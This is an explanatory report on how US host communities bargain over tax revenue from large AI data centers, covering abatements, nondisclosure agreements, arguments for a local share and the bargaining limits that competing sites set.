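# Local Disputes Over a Fair Share of the Gains From Large Data Centers

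## What a data center project is and which local bodies can tax it

A data center is a building, or a group of buildings, that houses computer servers and the power supply, cooling machinery and backup generators that keep them running. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026) reports that most older data centers have an electrical load of one or two megawatts or less, while new requests to connect to the grid generally exceed 100 megawatts and can approach 1,000 (one gigawatt). Projects of that size bring a host community (the local residents and governments) more taxable property than it may ever have had, along with disputes over who should get the tax revenue.

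A hyperscale data center is a very large one that a cloud or AI company runs for its own computing. The owner of a colocation data center rents space to other companies, which usually bring their own servers, so one company may owe tax on the building and others on the servers. Many projects fall between these two types. Oracle and other partners build and own much of the capacity used by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and reserve it for OpenAI alone, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI调整数据中心选址政策* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters story. The developer, the company that acquires the site and seeks the approvals, may therefore not be the eventual user.

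### One campus in numbers

In February 2026, Meta broke ground on a hyperscale data center campus in Lebanon, Indiana. The campus will cost more than $10 billion and cover 1,500 acres, with ten data center buildings and three support buildings, according to the state economic development agency's announcement, *Gov. Braun Breaks Ground on $10B Meta Data Center Campus* (IEDC, 2026). *Details on long-expected Meta data center campus unveiled* (Kelly, 2026) puts the floor space at four million square feet, equivalent to about 92 acres, or 6 percent of the land.

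Meta (2026) puts the campus's capacity at one gigawatt. All of New Orleans drew about 1.2 gigawatts on a recent peak summer day (Axios, *Meta confirms expansion of $50B data center*, 2026). Meta expects more than 4,000 construction jobs at the peak and about 300 permanent jobs, and hopes to open the first phase in late 2027 or early 2028. It also plans to spend more than $120 million on water infrastructure, roads, transmission lines and other utility upgrades.

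The Lebanon project is large, but Meta's $50 billion campus in Louisiana is larger. It will employ about 7,500 people during construction and 1,000 once it is operating, and the local utility will need ten new power plants to serve it.

### Taxes, tax breaks and agreements

Property tax is a yearly charge on the assessed value of property, and a city, a county and a school district may each tax the same property at its own rate. Land and buildings are real property. Many states also tax movable business equipment, including a data center's servers, as personal property.

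A tax abatement is an agreement that removes part or all of a project's property tax for a set number of years. The city council of Trenton, Ohio, gave the developer Prologis 75 percent off the tax on the value of the buildings in a 250-megawatt project for 15 years, according to WYSU's *Trenton approves 15-year tax abatement for data center* (2026). IBJ's *Meta’s planned $800M investment in Lebanon could lead to $4.8B, mayor says* reported that Lebanon gave Meta half off its real property tax for ten years and a full exemption from the equipment tax for 35 years.

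Some developers make a payment in lieu of taxes (PILOT), a negotiated yearly sum that replaces the abated tax and is usually lower. The National Association of Counties (NACo) notes that a PILOT can also compensate a locality when a project sits on tax-exempt land.

A sales-tax exemption is a separate break, usually granted by the state, that covers purchases of data center equipment and sometimes electricity. In Texas, it applies to the state's 6.25 percent tax on servers, software, cooling systems, generators and power, according to The Texas Tribune. Indiana gave Meta's Lebanon campus a 35-year exemption on condition that the company invest at least $1 billion in the first six years, and further investment can extend it to a total of 50 years. The city had no part in granting the exemption, and in late 2024 its mayor did not expect the state to add any specific incentives.

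Local governments can also create a tax increment financing (TIF) district. They set aside the growth in the district's property tax revenue to pay for development there, such as roads and pipes, rather than putting it straight into the general budget.

Other instruments put obligations on the developer. An exaction is land, money or works that a government requires in return for a building permit. A community benefit agreement (CBA) is a contract in which a developer promises payments or conduct to a host community, though many are titled "development agreement." A clawback is a clause that requires a company to return tax breaks or payments if it breaks its promises. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *What's with all the secret data center agreements?* (2026), a local ordinance goes through public comment and applies to every project that meets its definition of a data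 center, while a CBA covers one project and can be developed with fewer chances for residents to speak.

### Who decides and who collects

Powers differ from state to state, so the table gives the usual pattern.

| Party | What it decides | What it collects, pays or bears |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which site to pursue and which terms to accept | Pays for land and construction; owes property tax on what it owns |
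| Eventual user | Whether to occupy or lease the site, and when to replace servers | Owes equipment tax on servers it owns; pays for power, directly or through rent |
| Utility | How and when it can supply electricity or water | Collects charges; may pass the cost of new plants and lines to other customers |
| City or village | Zoning within its limits, annexation, its own tax agreements | Collects property tax; provides local services |
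| County | Zoning outside cities in many states; its own tax agreements | Collects property tax; provides county services |
| School district | Usually nothing about land use | Collects property tax; can lose revenue through an abatement |
| Development authority | Whom to recruit, what to offer, sometimes whom to sell land to | Bears the costs of recruitment and of preparing sites |
| State | The rules for local tax breaks, sales-tax exemptions, many utility and environmental permits | Collects sales tax, or gives it up |
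| Neighbors | Nothing directly, except where they can force a referendum | Bear noise, traffic and any rise in utility bills; share in local tax revenue if they live inside the boundary |

The boundary in the last row causes a good deal of trouble. In Wisconsin, the village of DeForest considered annexing 1,600 acres of the neighboring town of Vienna for a data center proposed by the developer QTS. Annexation moves land into another municipality, which can then zone and tax it. One leader of the opposition lived in Vienna, so he and his neighbors could not vote for the village board that would decide on the annexation. Wisconsin Watch's *At least 4 Wisconsin communities signed secrecy deals for billion-dollar data centers* (2026) describes this case and another in which the city of Kenosha annexed land from the town of Paris after Microsoft had bought 240 acres there.

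### From land option to operation

A project begins with a site search that residents do not see. The developer compares several towns and may take an option on land, which is a paid right to buy at an agreed price within a set period. It approaches the local economic development office while it is still comparing, and often asks officials to sign a nondisclosure agreement. Private land deals of this kind need no public vote, though a public owner has to agree to sell. (Meta was buying its Lebanon site from the state development agency.)

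Land use approval is normally the first public approval a data center project needs. Where the zoning code does not already allow a data center, the city or county has to rezone the land or issue a special use permit, generally after a hearing, and then approve a site plan. Maryland Tech Council's *Data Center Development Approval Process* (2026) estimates 12 to 24 months for rezoning in that state and six to nine months for the site plan. Developers can expect requests for exactions during these approvals, and Reed Smith's *Data Centers* (2025) advises them to consider the legal basis for each one.

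Some projects avoid a rezoning vote. Texas counties generally have no zoning power, so a developer who builds outside city limits may not need rezoning. In Menomonie, Wisconsin, the city council changed its land-use ordinance in April 2024 to count data centers as "warehousing". The public did not hear about a $1.6 billion proposal until July 2025. The council reversed the change in January 2026, after the mayor had put the project on hold.

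The council or county board that would give up the revenue must also vote on the tax agreement. Lebanon's council approved its package after more than two years of talks. Meta was then planning an $800 million first phase and up to $4.8 billion over six phases, and promised the city $1.5 million a year for each phase it completed. By the groundbreaking, the planned investment had more than doubled to over $10 billion, but the promised payment was still $1.5 million a year per phase.

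Utility contracts are the next step, although in practice the developer negotiates them alongside everything else. Lebanon's city-owned utility set aside 500,000 gallons of water a day for Meta's first phase. Local governments mostly don't control electricity. In Texas, a large data center needs approval from ERCOT, the operator of the state's grid. By June, ERCOT had received requests for more than five times the most power it has ever delivered. Energy experts told The Texas Tribune that developers will probably not build all of these projects, since some file requests early in the hope of finding a tenant later. A town can therefore spend months negotiating over a data center that is never built.

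During construction, staff mostly handle the remaining grading and building permits, which take a few months at most in the Maryland schedule. Spending continues after the campus opens. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, says data center hardware needs to be replaced every three to five years. Replacement ordinarily requires no new vote because the tax terms are already in place. At that rate, Lebanon's 35-year equipment abatement would cover at least seven generations of servers.

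### Nondisclosure agreements

A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract to keep information secret, and economic development agencies were signing them long before the AI boom. *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?* (Saxena, 2026) reports the industry's reasons, given on a conference panel by Stacie McDonald, whose firm helps developers communicate with residents. She said that secrecy keeps rival towns from learning which properties a developer is considering, and that developers also want to protect possible tenants' names, financing and engineering plans. These are ordinary commercial motives, but the secrecy also means a town may not know which other towns it is bidding against.

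Local officials commonly sign NDAs about data center projects. NBC News' *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025) reviewed more than 30 proposals in 14 states and found that in most of them, local officials had signed NDAs and dealt with apparent shell companies, which can hide who is behind a project. In a University of Mary Washington survey cited by Bisnow, 25 of 31 local officials in Virginia had signed an NDA. North Mankato, Minnesota, agreed to one within five minutes of a developer's emailed request, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune.

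Nondisclosure agreements leave residents less time to respond to a project. In Beaver Dam, Wisconsin, a city of 16,000, the local development corporation signed one in December 2023 with a shell company named Balloonist LLC. The agreement barred the corporation from disclosing even that a project existed. In July 2024 the city council voted 12–0 for a predevelopment agreement with a second shell company, and in November it created a TIF district. No agenda or minutes from either meeting mentioned a data center. The public announcement came in February 2025, and Meta did not confirm until December 2025 that it was the company behind the $1 billion project.

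The head of the development corporation told Wisconsin Watch that for months nobody knew whether the project would happen, and that the city had been as open as it could. That uncertainty explains silence during the first conversations better than silence at a council vote. Tricia Braun, who runs the Wisconsin Data Center Coalition and defends early confidentiality, wants the public to hear about a proposal once it is ready for elected officials to consider, but Beaver Dam had not told the public even by then.

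Secrecy sometimes continues after a project becomes public. Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) describes a meeting in Boyce, Louisiana, where officials and company representatives told residents that an outside study had found negligible environmental impact, then acknowledged that they would not release it. A host community can push back, as Lebanon's mayor did by insisting that Meta let the city name the company on the night of the council vote, because residents would not be comfortable approving such a large investment by an unknown company.

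Several of the biggest companies have since pledged to stop using NDAs with local governments, including Microsoft in March 2026, Amazon in October, and OpenAI in the week of the November elections. In those elections, 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centers went against the industry, according to a Ballotpedia count reported by 凤凰网. OpenAI still wants protection for security information, trade secrets and competitively sensitive material, according to *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (Deutscher, 2026). The larger gap is that a company's pledge may not bind its partners. Saxena found that an OpenAI project in Wisconsin still involved two confidentiality agreements between the company's partners and a state agency.

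Legislatures have moved more slowly. By August 2026, lawmakers in more than a dozen states had introduced bills against these NDAs, but only Delaware's legislature had passed a transparency measure (Miller, 2026, *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success*). Florida's legislature removed a proposed ban on NDAs from its data center bill and instead allowed them for up to 12 months, according to FlaglerLive.

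### The questions in dispute

Brookings' *The local implications of data centers for rural communities in the US* (2026) reports that participants in a symposium on rural data centers saw the allocation of benefits and risks as the central question. Local disputes raise three questions about that allocation. The first is why a host should get a share at all, when the developer has bought its land and will pay whatever tax the law requires. The second is whether the gains exceed the costs. People can disagree about this even when they all accept that the host has some claim, and the symposium found that local leaders lack good benchmarks for judging an offer. The third is whether companies keep their promises. Lebanon's equipment abatement runs for 35 years, far longer than most of the officials who negotiated it are likely to stay in office, and someone will have to check each year that Meta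 has kept its commitments.

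## Why host communities claim a share of the gains

There are five common arguments for giving a host community a share of the gains. People at public hearings tend not to distinguish between them, but the arguments justify payments of very different sizes, and some justify paying a recipient other than the town.

An invented example shows how these arguments differ. Suppose a site is worth $100 million more to a developer than its next-best site, mainly because the utility can connect it two years sooner. Over the life of the project, the data center would cost the neighbors $20 million in noise, strained water supplies and risk, and would cost the town $10 million in roads, fire protection and other services. If nobody has yet paid those costs, the surplus is $100 million minus $30 million, or $70 million. Compensation and benefit taxation can together justify payments of up to $30 million.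 The arguments from site value and from consent can justify further payments out of the developer's profit. The argument from ability to pay doesn't depend on any of these figures.

### Arguments that cover costs

The compensation argument holds that whoever profits from an activity should compensate others for the harm it does them. People who live near a data center bear the noise, the competition for water and the risk that the company will leave an empty building behind, and they did not choose any of it. On this view, the developer owes them the cost of the harm for as long as it lasts. Economists add the practical reason that a developer that has to pay for noise will look for quieter fans.

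The developer can answer that the law already decides which harms require compensation. A new supermarket brings traffic and takes customers from the old one, and nobody compensates the people it harms. By the same reasoning, neighbors of a data center that stays within the local noise limit have lost nothing they had a right to. This argument is fair where the zoning code already allowed a data center on the site. It is much weaker where the developer needs a rezoning, because the neighbors bought their homes under rules that prohibited one, and the developer is asking the town to change those rules.

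Deciding whom to compensate is harder, because a data center's harms fall on different people. *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans* (Clark, Halsey and Alvarez 2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 2,187 Americans in which more than 45 percent named electricity use as their main environmental concern about data centers, 27 percent named water use and only 5 percent named noise. Noise affects the nearest houses, while a rise in electricity prices affects customers throughout the utility's territory, most of whom may live outside the host town. A payment to the town would not reach those customers, so compensation for higher power costs should come through their bills. A payment to the town also does little for households next to the cooling fans if the town spends it on a new park.

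Benefit taxation rests on a different premise, that a business should pay for the public services it uses. A company with $10 billion of property in one place clearly benefits from a good fire department, and its construction trucks wear out the roads. On this argument, the company owes its share of the cost of those services.

School funding complicates the benefit principle. Schools take the largest part of the property tax in much of the United States, but the families of the 300 or so permanent employees at Meta's Lebanon campus would add few pupils for a project of that size. Applied strictly, the principle would tax a data center less than the ordinary property tax does, so a developer could cite it in support of an abatement.

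A broader version of the argument avoids this result. Fischel (2014), an economist at Dartmouth College, describes "perfect zoning," under which a town reviews every proposed development and weighs its benefits and costs to the community. The tax becomes one of the conditions for approval. A firm that accepts those conditions gets a location it values at least as much as the tax, so the tax does not drive away worthwhile projects as other taxes can. Fischel thinks zoning in the United States is closer to this than many of his colleagues believe. But the firm now pays for permission to locate there as well as for services such as fire protection, and the charge for permission can be far higher than the cost of the services. This makes the argument largely the same as the one from consent.

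### Arguments that reach into profit

John Stuart Mill complained in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848) that landowners grow richer as society develops around them, without working or taking risks. He proposed taxing future increases in land value, which later writers called the "unearned increment." The American journalist Henry George went further in *Progress and Poverty* (1879), proposing to tax away nearly all the rent of land and abolish other taxes. Both relied on the fact that nobody produces land, so taxing its value does not reduce the supply.

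Under the site value argument, the public can claim the part of a data center site's value that came from its location and from public works. A field beside a high-voltage line is worth far more to a developer than an identical field twenty miles away, and its owner did not build the line. In the invented example, the public's share could be as much as $100 million, less anything the landowner or developer contributed.

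If creating the site's value is what gives someone a claim to the gains, the state or the utility's customers often have a better claim than the host community. Customers across a whole region paid for the power line, and private companies often laid the fiber-optic cable, while the town may have built only the road and the water main. A town can reply that its contribution is sometimes substantial, as in Lebanon, where the city-owned utility reserved water for Meta's first phase. It can add that the property tax is the main tax on land and that local governments collect it, but this is a practical argument and does not really show that the town deserves the money.

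The gain may also have gone to someone other than the developer. If a farmer sold the field at a price that already included the value added by the power line, the farmer received the unearned increment and the developer paid for it in full. A town can avoid charging the wrong party by announcing a land value tax before the sale, since buyers will then offer less for the land.

The argument cannot justify most of the tax that a data center would ordinarily pay. Even at $100,000 an acre, Lebanon's 1,500 acres would be worth $150 million, at most 1.5 percent of the planned investment. Nearly everything else on the site is buildings and servers, which George would have exempted because somebody had to make and pay for them.

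A community that controls zoning can refuse a data center. According to the consent argument, it therefore in effect owns the right to admit one and may sell that right. Fischel (1999) writes in *Zoning and Land Use Regulation* that zoning gives the people who control local politics an interest in every landowner's property, and that voters in most communities will accept development that raises the value of their homes.

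Fischel and another economist, Michelle White, had each developed a model of this kind in 1975. In both, a firm brings a town tax revenue but does some damage to the local environment. Residents gain from admitting the firm if they value the money more than what they give up, and the firm gains if the site is worth more to it than what it pays. In Fischel's model, the firm's taxes, beyond the cost of serving it, are the price of the environmental quality residents lose. When many similar towns compete for the firm, that price tends to fall toward the cost of the damage.

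White was more concerned with towns that have something like a monopoly. Under what she called "fiscal-squeeze" zoning, a town sets its rules to get the largest possible contribution from newcomers, which can be much more than they cost the town. In the invented example, any payment between $30 million and $100 million leaves both sides better off. The final payment depends on each side's alternatives and on the law governing exactions.

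A community's right to consent to a data center includes the right to accept one. The town of Jay, Maine, had approved a data center at a paper mill that closed in 2023. When the legislature passed an 18-month moratorium on hyperscale data centers, Governor Janet Mills vetoed it and said she would have signed it with an exemption for Jay, according to Clark and colleagues. Without that exemption, the statewide moratorium would have overridden the town's approval.

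The landowner has the best objection. Legislatures gave towns the power to zone so that they could prevent harm, and a town that restricts a farm only to sell an exception is selling a right it took from the farmer. The strength of this objection depends on when the town imposed the restriction. Someone who bought farmland when the code already ruled out industrial use paid a price that reflected the restriction, and has no special claim to the profit from lifting it. An owner whose town imposed the restriction after data center companies showed interest has a much better complaint.

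### Ability to pay

A company that can spend $10 billion on one campus can afford to give its host community something. Many income taxes take a larger share from the rich because a dollar matters less to them, and the ability-to-pay argument applies the same reasoning to technology companies. It would justify a payment that rises with the company's income, regardless of how much the data center burdens its neighbors.

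Brookings' *Why community benefit agreements are necessary for data centers* (2026) describes a proposal under which a company would pay at least 0.5 percent of its gross revenue each year into a locally run fund for infrastructure, education or public services. The paper describes the fund's aim as having companies contribute in proportion to their revenue, but it bases its own case for community benefit agreements on reciprocity, the idea that developers and host communities should each give something to the other.

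Revenue is an awkward base for a local charge because a hyperscale data center usually serves its owner's own computing and has no separate revenue. Leased capacity, however, does have a price. Clark and colleagues report that Anthropic pays $15 billion a year to use data centers owned by SpaceX. A 0.5 percent charge on that payment would come to $75 million a year, which the host communities would have to divide among themselves.

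The more serious problem is that a company's ability to pay doesn't explain why this town should receive the money. A poor county with no data center has as good a claim on Meta's profits, perhaps a better one, and a national tax on those profits could spread the revenue more widely. A company also isn't quite like a rich person, since its shareholders, employees and customers ultimately bear what it pays. The company's wealth works better as a supplementary argument, giving a host that has established a claim on other grounds a reason not to settle for the lowest figure in the range.

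### A data center that imposes no costs

Now suppose the data center in the example can't be heard beyond its fence and recycles its water. The developer has paid for the center's own power plant and access road, employs a fire crew for it, and has left a deposit to cover demolition. The site is still worth $100 million more to the developer than the next-best one.

| Argument | Payment for the original project | Payment for the version without costs |
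|---|---|---|
| Compensation | $20 million, to the people harmed | Nothing |
| Benefit taxation, strictly applied | $10 million, to the providers of services | Nothing |
| Site value | Up to $100 million, less what the owner contributed | The same |
| Consent | $30 million to $100 million, to the community | Anything up to $100 million |
| Ability to pay | Depends on the company's income | The same |

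The claim based on consent is the most debatable, because it depends on why the town has the power to refuse a project. If that power exists only to prevent harm, the town has no reason to refuse a harmless data center, and demanding money for permission looks like a toll. But if residents are entitled to decide what kind of place they live in, they may refuse even a harmless data center, and may therefore charge for allowing it.

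Many Americans would probably want to refuse a data center in their community. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), from the University of Virginia, describes a randomized experiment that compared data centers with warehouses, nuclear power plants and landfills. Respondents judged the other facilities on their own pros and cons, but judged data centers by their views of the AI industry as a whole. ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans' Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) reports a similar result. In its August survey of 2,007 adults, a majority supported building data centers when the stated purpose was online banking.

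An earlier poll suggested otherwise. Stephen Ansolabehere, who designed the November 2025 survey of 1,000 Americans, concluded that people judge data centers by their benefits and burdens, as they do other big industrial projects, according to the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices*. Opinion moved quickly in the months between the two studies, so both may have been right at the time, but the experiment is the better guide to late 2026. The experiment also complicates the consent argument, because a town that charges a silent data center for its connection to AI is charging for disapproval of AI, and it is not obvious that a zoning board should do that.

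### Objections to charging at all

Some objections apply to all five arguments. One is that people everywhere use the services that data centers provide, including the residents who want to be paid. If every town hosted its share of the facilities, towns could reasonably agree that they owed each other nothing, but Northern Virginia has a dense cluster of hundreds of data centers and most towns have none. When the benefits spread widely and the burdens stay local, the many people who gain can pay the few who lose and still be better off.

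Switzerland's nuclear industry applies this reasoning to its planned underground waste repository. swissnuclear's *Settlements and compensation* says the industry's voluntary payments recognize the host region's contribution to a task for society as a whole and compensate it for effects that the law does not already cover. gfs.bern's *Proposed deep repository for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance* reports that 71 percent of the Swiss public accept a reward for the host region if it is not excessive. It is harder to call a private data center a national task, but its owner also has customers who can share the cost.

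Another objection is that officials should not sell rights over land. An official who can charge for exceptions has a reason to make the rules stricter than they need to be, and a developer with enough money may buy approval for a project that officials should have rejected. Surveys suggest that the public dislikes this kind of trading. Oberholzer-Gee, Frey and colleagues (1995), in *Panik, Protest und Paralyse*, asked Swiss residents how the country should choose nuclear waste sites, and found that residents cared most about a fair procedure and that auctions were unpopular.

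Procedure also matters in the American disputes. Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026), in *The Infrastructure Divide*, used a language model to classify 798 Reddit posts about data centers, then grouped the arguments against the centers. Resource use made up 42.8 percent of those arguments, and disputed siting processes and secrecy made up 34.2 percent. Reddit users are not a representative sample of the country, but the second figure is large enough to suggest that money alone would leave many opponents unsatisfied. This is stronger evidence against private bargaining by officials than against payment itself, since a host community could publish the terms and put them to a vote.

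Economists tend to worry most that charging for permission discourages building. Fischel thinks zoning probably already leaves American land less densely built than it should be, partly because deals between voters and developers are hard to arrange. He also points to the endowment effect, people's tendency to demand more to give up something they have than they would have paid to get it. A single town can charge up to the value of its site's advantage without losing the project. But if every town charges, the developer has no free alternative, and projects that would barely have broken even will not go ahead.

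A charge does have that cost, but without one, a community may refuse the project. Koyama and colleagues cite an estimate that local opposition blocked or delayed $64 billion in US data center projects between May 2024 and March 2025. Clark and colleagues counted at least 88 cancellations since 2021 and more than 50 counties with bans, nearly all temporary. Payments would increase building if residents are willing to accept them in return for approving some projects they would otherwise refuse.

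### Whether payments win people over

The best-known evidence that they may not comes from Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village that the authorities were considering as a site for low- and intermediate-level nuclear waste. In 1993, interviewers for the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked 305 residents whether they would accept the repository, then asked again, adding that parliament had decided to compensate everyone in the host community. The first offer was between $2,175 and $6,525 per person per year, varying by respondent, and people who refused it got a higher one, up to $8,700.

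Support for accepting the waste fell from 50.8 percent without payment to 24.6 percent with it, and the size of the offer made no difference, according to a description of Frey and Oberholzer-Gee's 1997 paper in Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013). A second survey, of 206 residents elsewhere, found a smaller fall, from 41.0 to 27.4 percent. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee's explanation was that people who had been willing to accept the waste because it had to go somewhere stopped seeing this as a civic duty once someone offered to pay. They found little sign that respondents had taken a large offer to mean a large danger.

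Later votes complicate the survey result. Wolfenschiessen agreed by a 63 percent vote to host the company that would build and run the repository, according to *Swiss underground L/ILW repository at Wellenberg*. Voters in the wider canton of Nidwalden rejected the project in June 1995, by 52 to 48 percent, Migenda and Nold report in *The Swiss Concept*. In a second cantonal vote, on a smaller test project, 57.5 percent were against, but the village, which stood to gain financially, was again in favor, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The survey tested only an offer of cash to each resident, which is different from a benefit for the village as a whole. Still, the village voted yes both times, so the payments can hardly have driven away half of the project's supporters there.

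Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues (1990) surveyed 1,001 Nevada residents for *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada* and found that tax rebates did not significantly reduce opposition to the repository, or increase it. Residents' willingness to accept the repository depended on how serious they thought the risk to future generations was and how much they trusted the federal department that would manage it.

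Data centers are less frightening than nuclear waste, and few people feel a civic duty to host one, so there is less goodwill for money to crowd out. The closest test so far is the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), a June 2026 survey of more than 3,200 American adults. It found that 65 percent opposed a data center in their area. The 2,642 respondents who did not support one then said what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, and 22 percent wanted more than $1 million. The median rose with income, from $10,000 for households earning under $75,000 to $50,000 for those earning over $150,000.

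Paying $10,000 to every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million, or 2.4 percent of the cost of a $10 billion campus. If people meant what they told the survey, the payment would raise support to nearly 60 percent of adults. But the amounts people say they would accept are a poor guide to how they vote. The survey's question about payment also went only to people who did not already support a data center, so it could not have detected the Swiss effect, in which an offer of money drives existing supporters away.

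Offers to cover costs do well in polls. In one survey, three-quarters of respondents said they would be more supportive if developers offset residents' costs instead of raising them (Fernandez, 2026, *People against data centers are really opposed to a 'bad bargain'*), though people who are "more supportive" may still be opposed. *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that support for statewide moratoriums softens when companies commit to paying for related electricity costs and reducing local environmental damage. In a Rainey Center poll, 61 percent of voters wanted Congress to make binding a presidential pledge under which technology companies would supply their own power, while 15 percent thought the voluntary version was enough.

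Residents seem less grateful for ordinary tax revenue from data centers than its size would suggest. In Loudoun County, Virginia, taxes from data centers have nearly doubled school spending while homeowners' tax rates have fallen, according to The Next Web's *Most Americans don't want an AI data centre next door*. Yet Development Docket's *Virginia Voters Turn Sharply Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that the share of Virginia voters who would be comfortable with a new data center in their community fell from 69 percent in 2023 to 35 percent in 2026. Most of those voters live outside Loudoun and get none of its tax cuts, which may explain part of the fall. Another reason may be that few people think of the tax revenue. For *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026), Verasight asked 1,000 Americans what would be on their minds if someone proposed a data center nearby.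 Of these, 58.8 percent chose higher energy or water prices and 26.7 percent chose tax revenue.

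## What decides how large a share a community can get

A town can have a good argument for a share and still not know how much to ask for. The most a developer will pay depends on its other options, and the least the town should accept depends on what the project would cost it. Another invented example shows how these two limits combine.

### The bargaining range

Suppose a site is worth $500 million more to a developer than the next-best site, before any payment to the host community. The data center would cost the community $50 million in noise, strained water supplies, road repairs and other burdens. Both sides are better off with a deal than without one if everything the community receives over the life of the project, including property tax, totals between $50 million and $500 million. That leaves a surplus of $450 million for them to divide.

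An even split would give the host $275 million, which is $50 million to cover its costs plus half the surplus. But an even split isn't guaranteed. A developer that has to open by a certain date will concede more than one that can wait, and a town about to close a school for lack of money may settle for little more than its costs.

Now suppose a rival site, in a county that asks for nothing, is worth only $60 million less to the developer than the first. The developer will leave if the town wants more than $60 million, so the range shrinks to between $50 million and $60 million. The surplus falls to $10 million, although nothing about the town or the project has changed. If the ordinary property tax would have been $300 million, the town would have to give up at least $240 million of it, an 80 percent abatement, to keep the project.

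The most a town can ask for depends on its rival's terms as well as the rival's location. If the rival's residents would also bear $50 million in costs and insisted on full compensation, the first town could ask for up to $110 million. If the rival instead offered a $30 million subsidy, the first town could ask for at most $30 million and would do better to let the project go.

A town therefore needs to know whether the rival is real. The developer knows which other sites it is considering, and nondisclosure agreements can keep the town from finding out. A developer with no serious alternative can still mention one, and a town that believes it may give away $240 million for nothing. (The but-for share measures how much subsidized investment really did depend on the subsidy.)

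### Competition between towns

Economists disagree about how much harm this competition does. *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions* (Oates and Schwab, 1988) models towns that try to attract capital to raise local wages. Each town sets a tax or subsidy on capital and a standard for local environmental quality. If the residents are all similar workers and the majority decides, the town neither taxes nor subsidizes capital. It sets the environmental standard where residents' willingness to pay for a little more cleanliness equals the cost of providing it. Both choices are also best for society as a whole.

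In this argument, investors can earn the going return elsewhere and will not accept less in one small town. If the town taxes capital, some of it leaves, workers have less equipment, and their wages fall by more than the town collects in tax. A subsidy costs residents more than it adds to their wages. A looser environmental standard raises wages, but residents also live with the pollution, so they loosen the standard only as long as the extra pay is worth the added pollution to them.

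Oates and Schwab found that competition distorts both fiscal and environmental choices if residents differ or if the town taxes capital. A town that taxes capital gets revenue from each new project on top of any wages, which gives it a reason to tolerate too much pollution. Data centers fit these conditions much better than the ones under which competition is efficient. They employ few people for their size and offer mainly tax revenue, and households next to the site have different interests from taxpayers across town.

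The model also assumes that capital would earn about as much in many other places, which fits a town with a close rival. A town whose site has a $500 million advantage could tax the project heavily without losing it, and a zero tax would give that advantage to the developer.

The argument that bidding between towns causes a race to the bottom starts from the observation that it often changes where a data center is built but not whether it is built. Suppose two towns would each have charged $200 million, but bid each other down to $60 million. The developer keeps the other $140 million, and the winning town has that much less for schools or tax cuts. Each town acted sensibly given the other's bids, but on average both would have done better by agreeing not to undercut each other.

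At $60 million, the winning town still covers its $50 million in costs. Bidding does more serious damage when it pushes the town's share below the costs, which can happen if they fall on people who can't vote there or if officials estimate them wrongly. If three towns would each bear $50 million in costs, but their officials estimate $30 million, $50 million and $70 million, the town with the lowest estimate can make the most generous offer. It then wins a project that may leave it worse off. A mistake of that size is easy to make because local leaders have few good benchmarks for judging an offer.

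### Scarce power and fast connection

Access to electricity may now let some host communities avoid this competition. Ma (2026) reviews earlier work in *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* and calls power availability and grid capacity the dominant constraint on where data centers go. A grid connection that looks feasible on paper may still need costly upgrades before the supply is reliable. Water has also become more important, but access to power often overrides it. Developers also consider tax incentives, but rank them low.

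Speed matters because delay costs the developer money. Suppose a developer expects a project to earn $2 billion more than it costs, in today's money, and uses a 10 percent interest rate to value delay. Waiting one year costs it about $180 million, and waiting two years costs about $350 million, even if nothing else goes wrong. The loss is larger if a competitor signs up the customers in the meantime. The developer could therefore justify paying several hundred million dollars for a site that the utility can connect two years sooner, provided no other site can match the date.

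The long queue for power in Texas suggests that such sites are scarce. Data centers made up about 89 percent of the large projects in the queue in May 2026, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Speculative requests make the shortage look worse than it is, but developers still have to wait in the same queue.

Scarcity makes a site more valuable but does not necessarily give the town bargaining power. If a private utility controls the connection and the land needs no rezoning, the town has no way to charge for what makes the site scarce, and the landowner may collect most of that value in the sale price. A city with its own water or electric utility is in a stronger position. Developers can also generate their own power, which makes them less dependent on a particular site and lets more sites compete for the project. The plan for Comanche Circle, a 2,100-acre project in Hood County, Texas,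 mentions a possible gas plant on the site.

### Before and after construction

A host's bargaining position also changes over time. Before approval, the developer needs the host's consent but can still go elsewhere. After construction, the developer has spent billions of dollars on buildings it cannot move.

Suppose a campus costs $10 billion to build, brings in $2 billion a year and costs $700 million a year to run. That leaves $1.3 billion a year, of which the developer needs $1.2 billion to repay its investors. It will build only if it expects to pay no more than $100 million a year in tax. Once the campus is open, the $10 billion is spent whether or not the campus keeps running. If the town then raised the tax to $1 billion a year, the investors would lose heavily, but the developer would still lose less by staying open than by closing.

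Raymond Vernon, an economist at Harvard, called this pattern the "obsolescing bargain" in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). He was writing about mining and oil companies, which often got generous terms from governments that needed their money and expertise. Once a mine was producing, the government needed the company less and the company could not move the mine, so the government asked for more.

A data center is less exposed than a mine to a heavy tax imposed after it is built. Servers make up much of its value, and the company can install the next generation of them elsewhere, although the buildings, substations and cooling systems have to stay. It can also hold back later phases of the campus. Many state constitutions make it harder for a town to single out a data center because they require uniform taxation of similar property, and an increase in the general rate would raise homeowners' taxes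 too.

Still, a developer has to allow for the risk. If it sees a one-in-four chance that the town will later take an extra $400 million, the site is worth about $100 million less to it. Lenders also want to know what taxes will be over the life of their loans. A contract that fixes the tax terms for 10 to 30 years removes much of this risk, which is why developers want one. Trenton's abatement lasts 15 years, and Lebanon's equipment exemption lasts 35.

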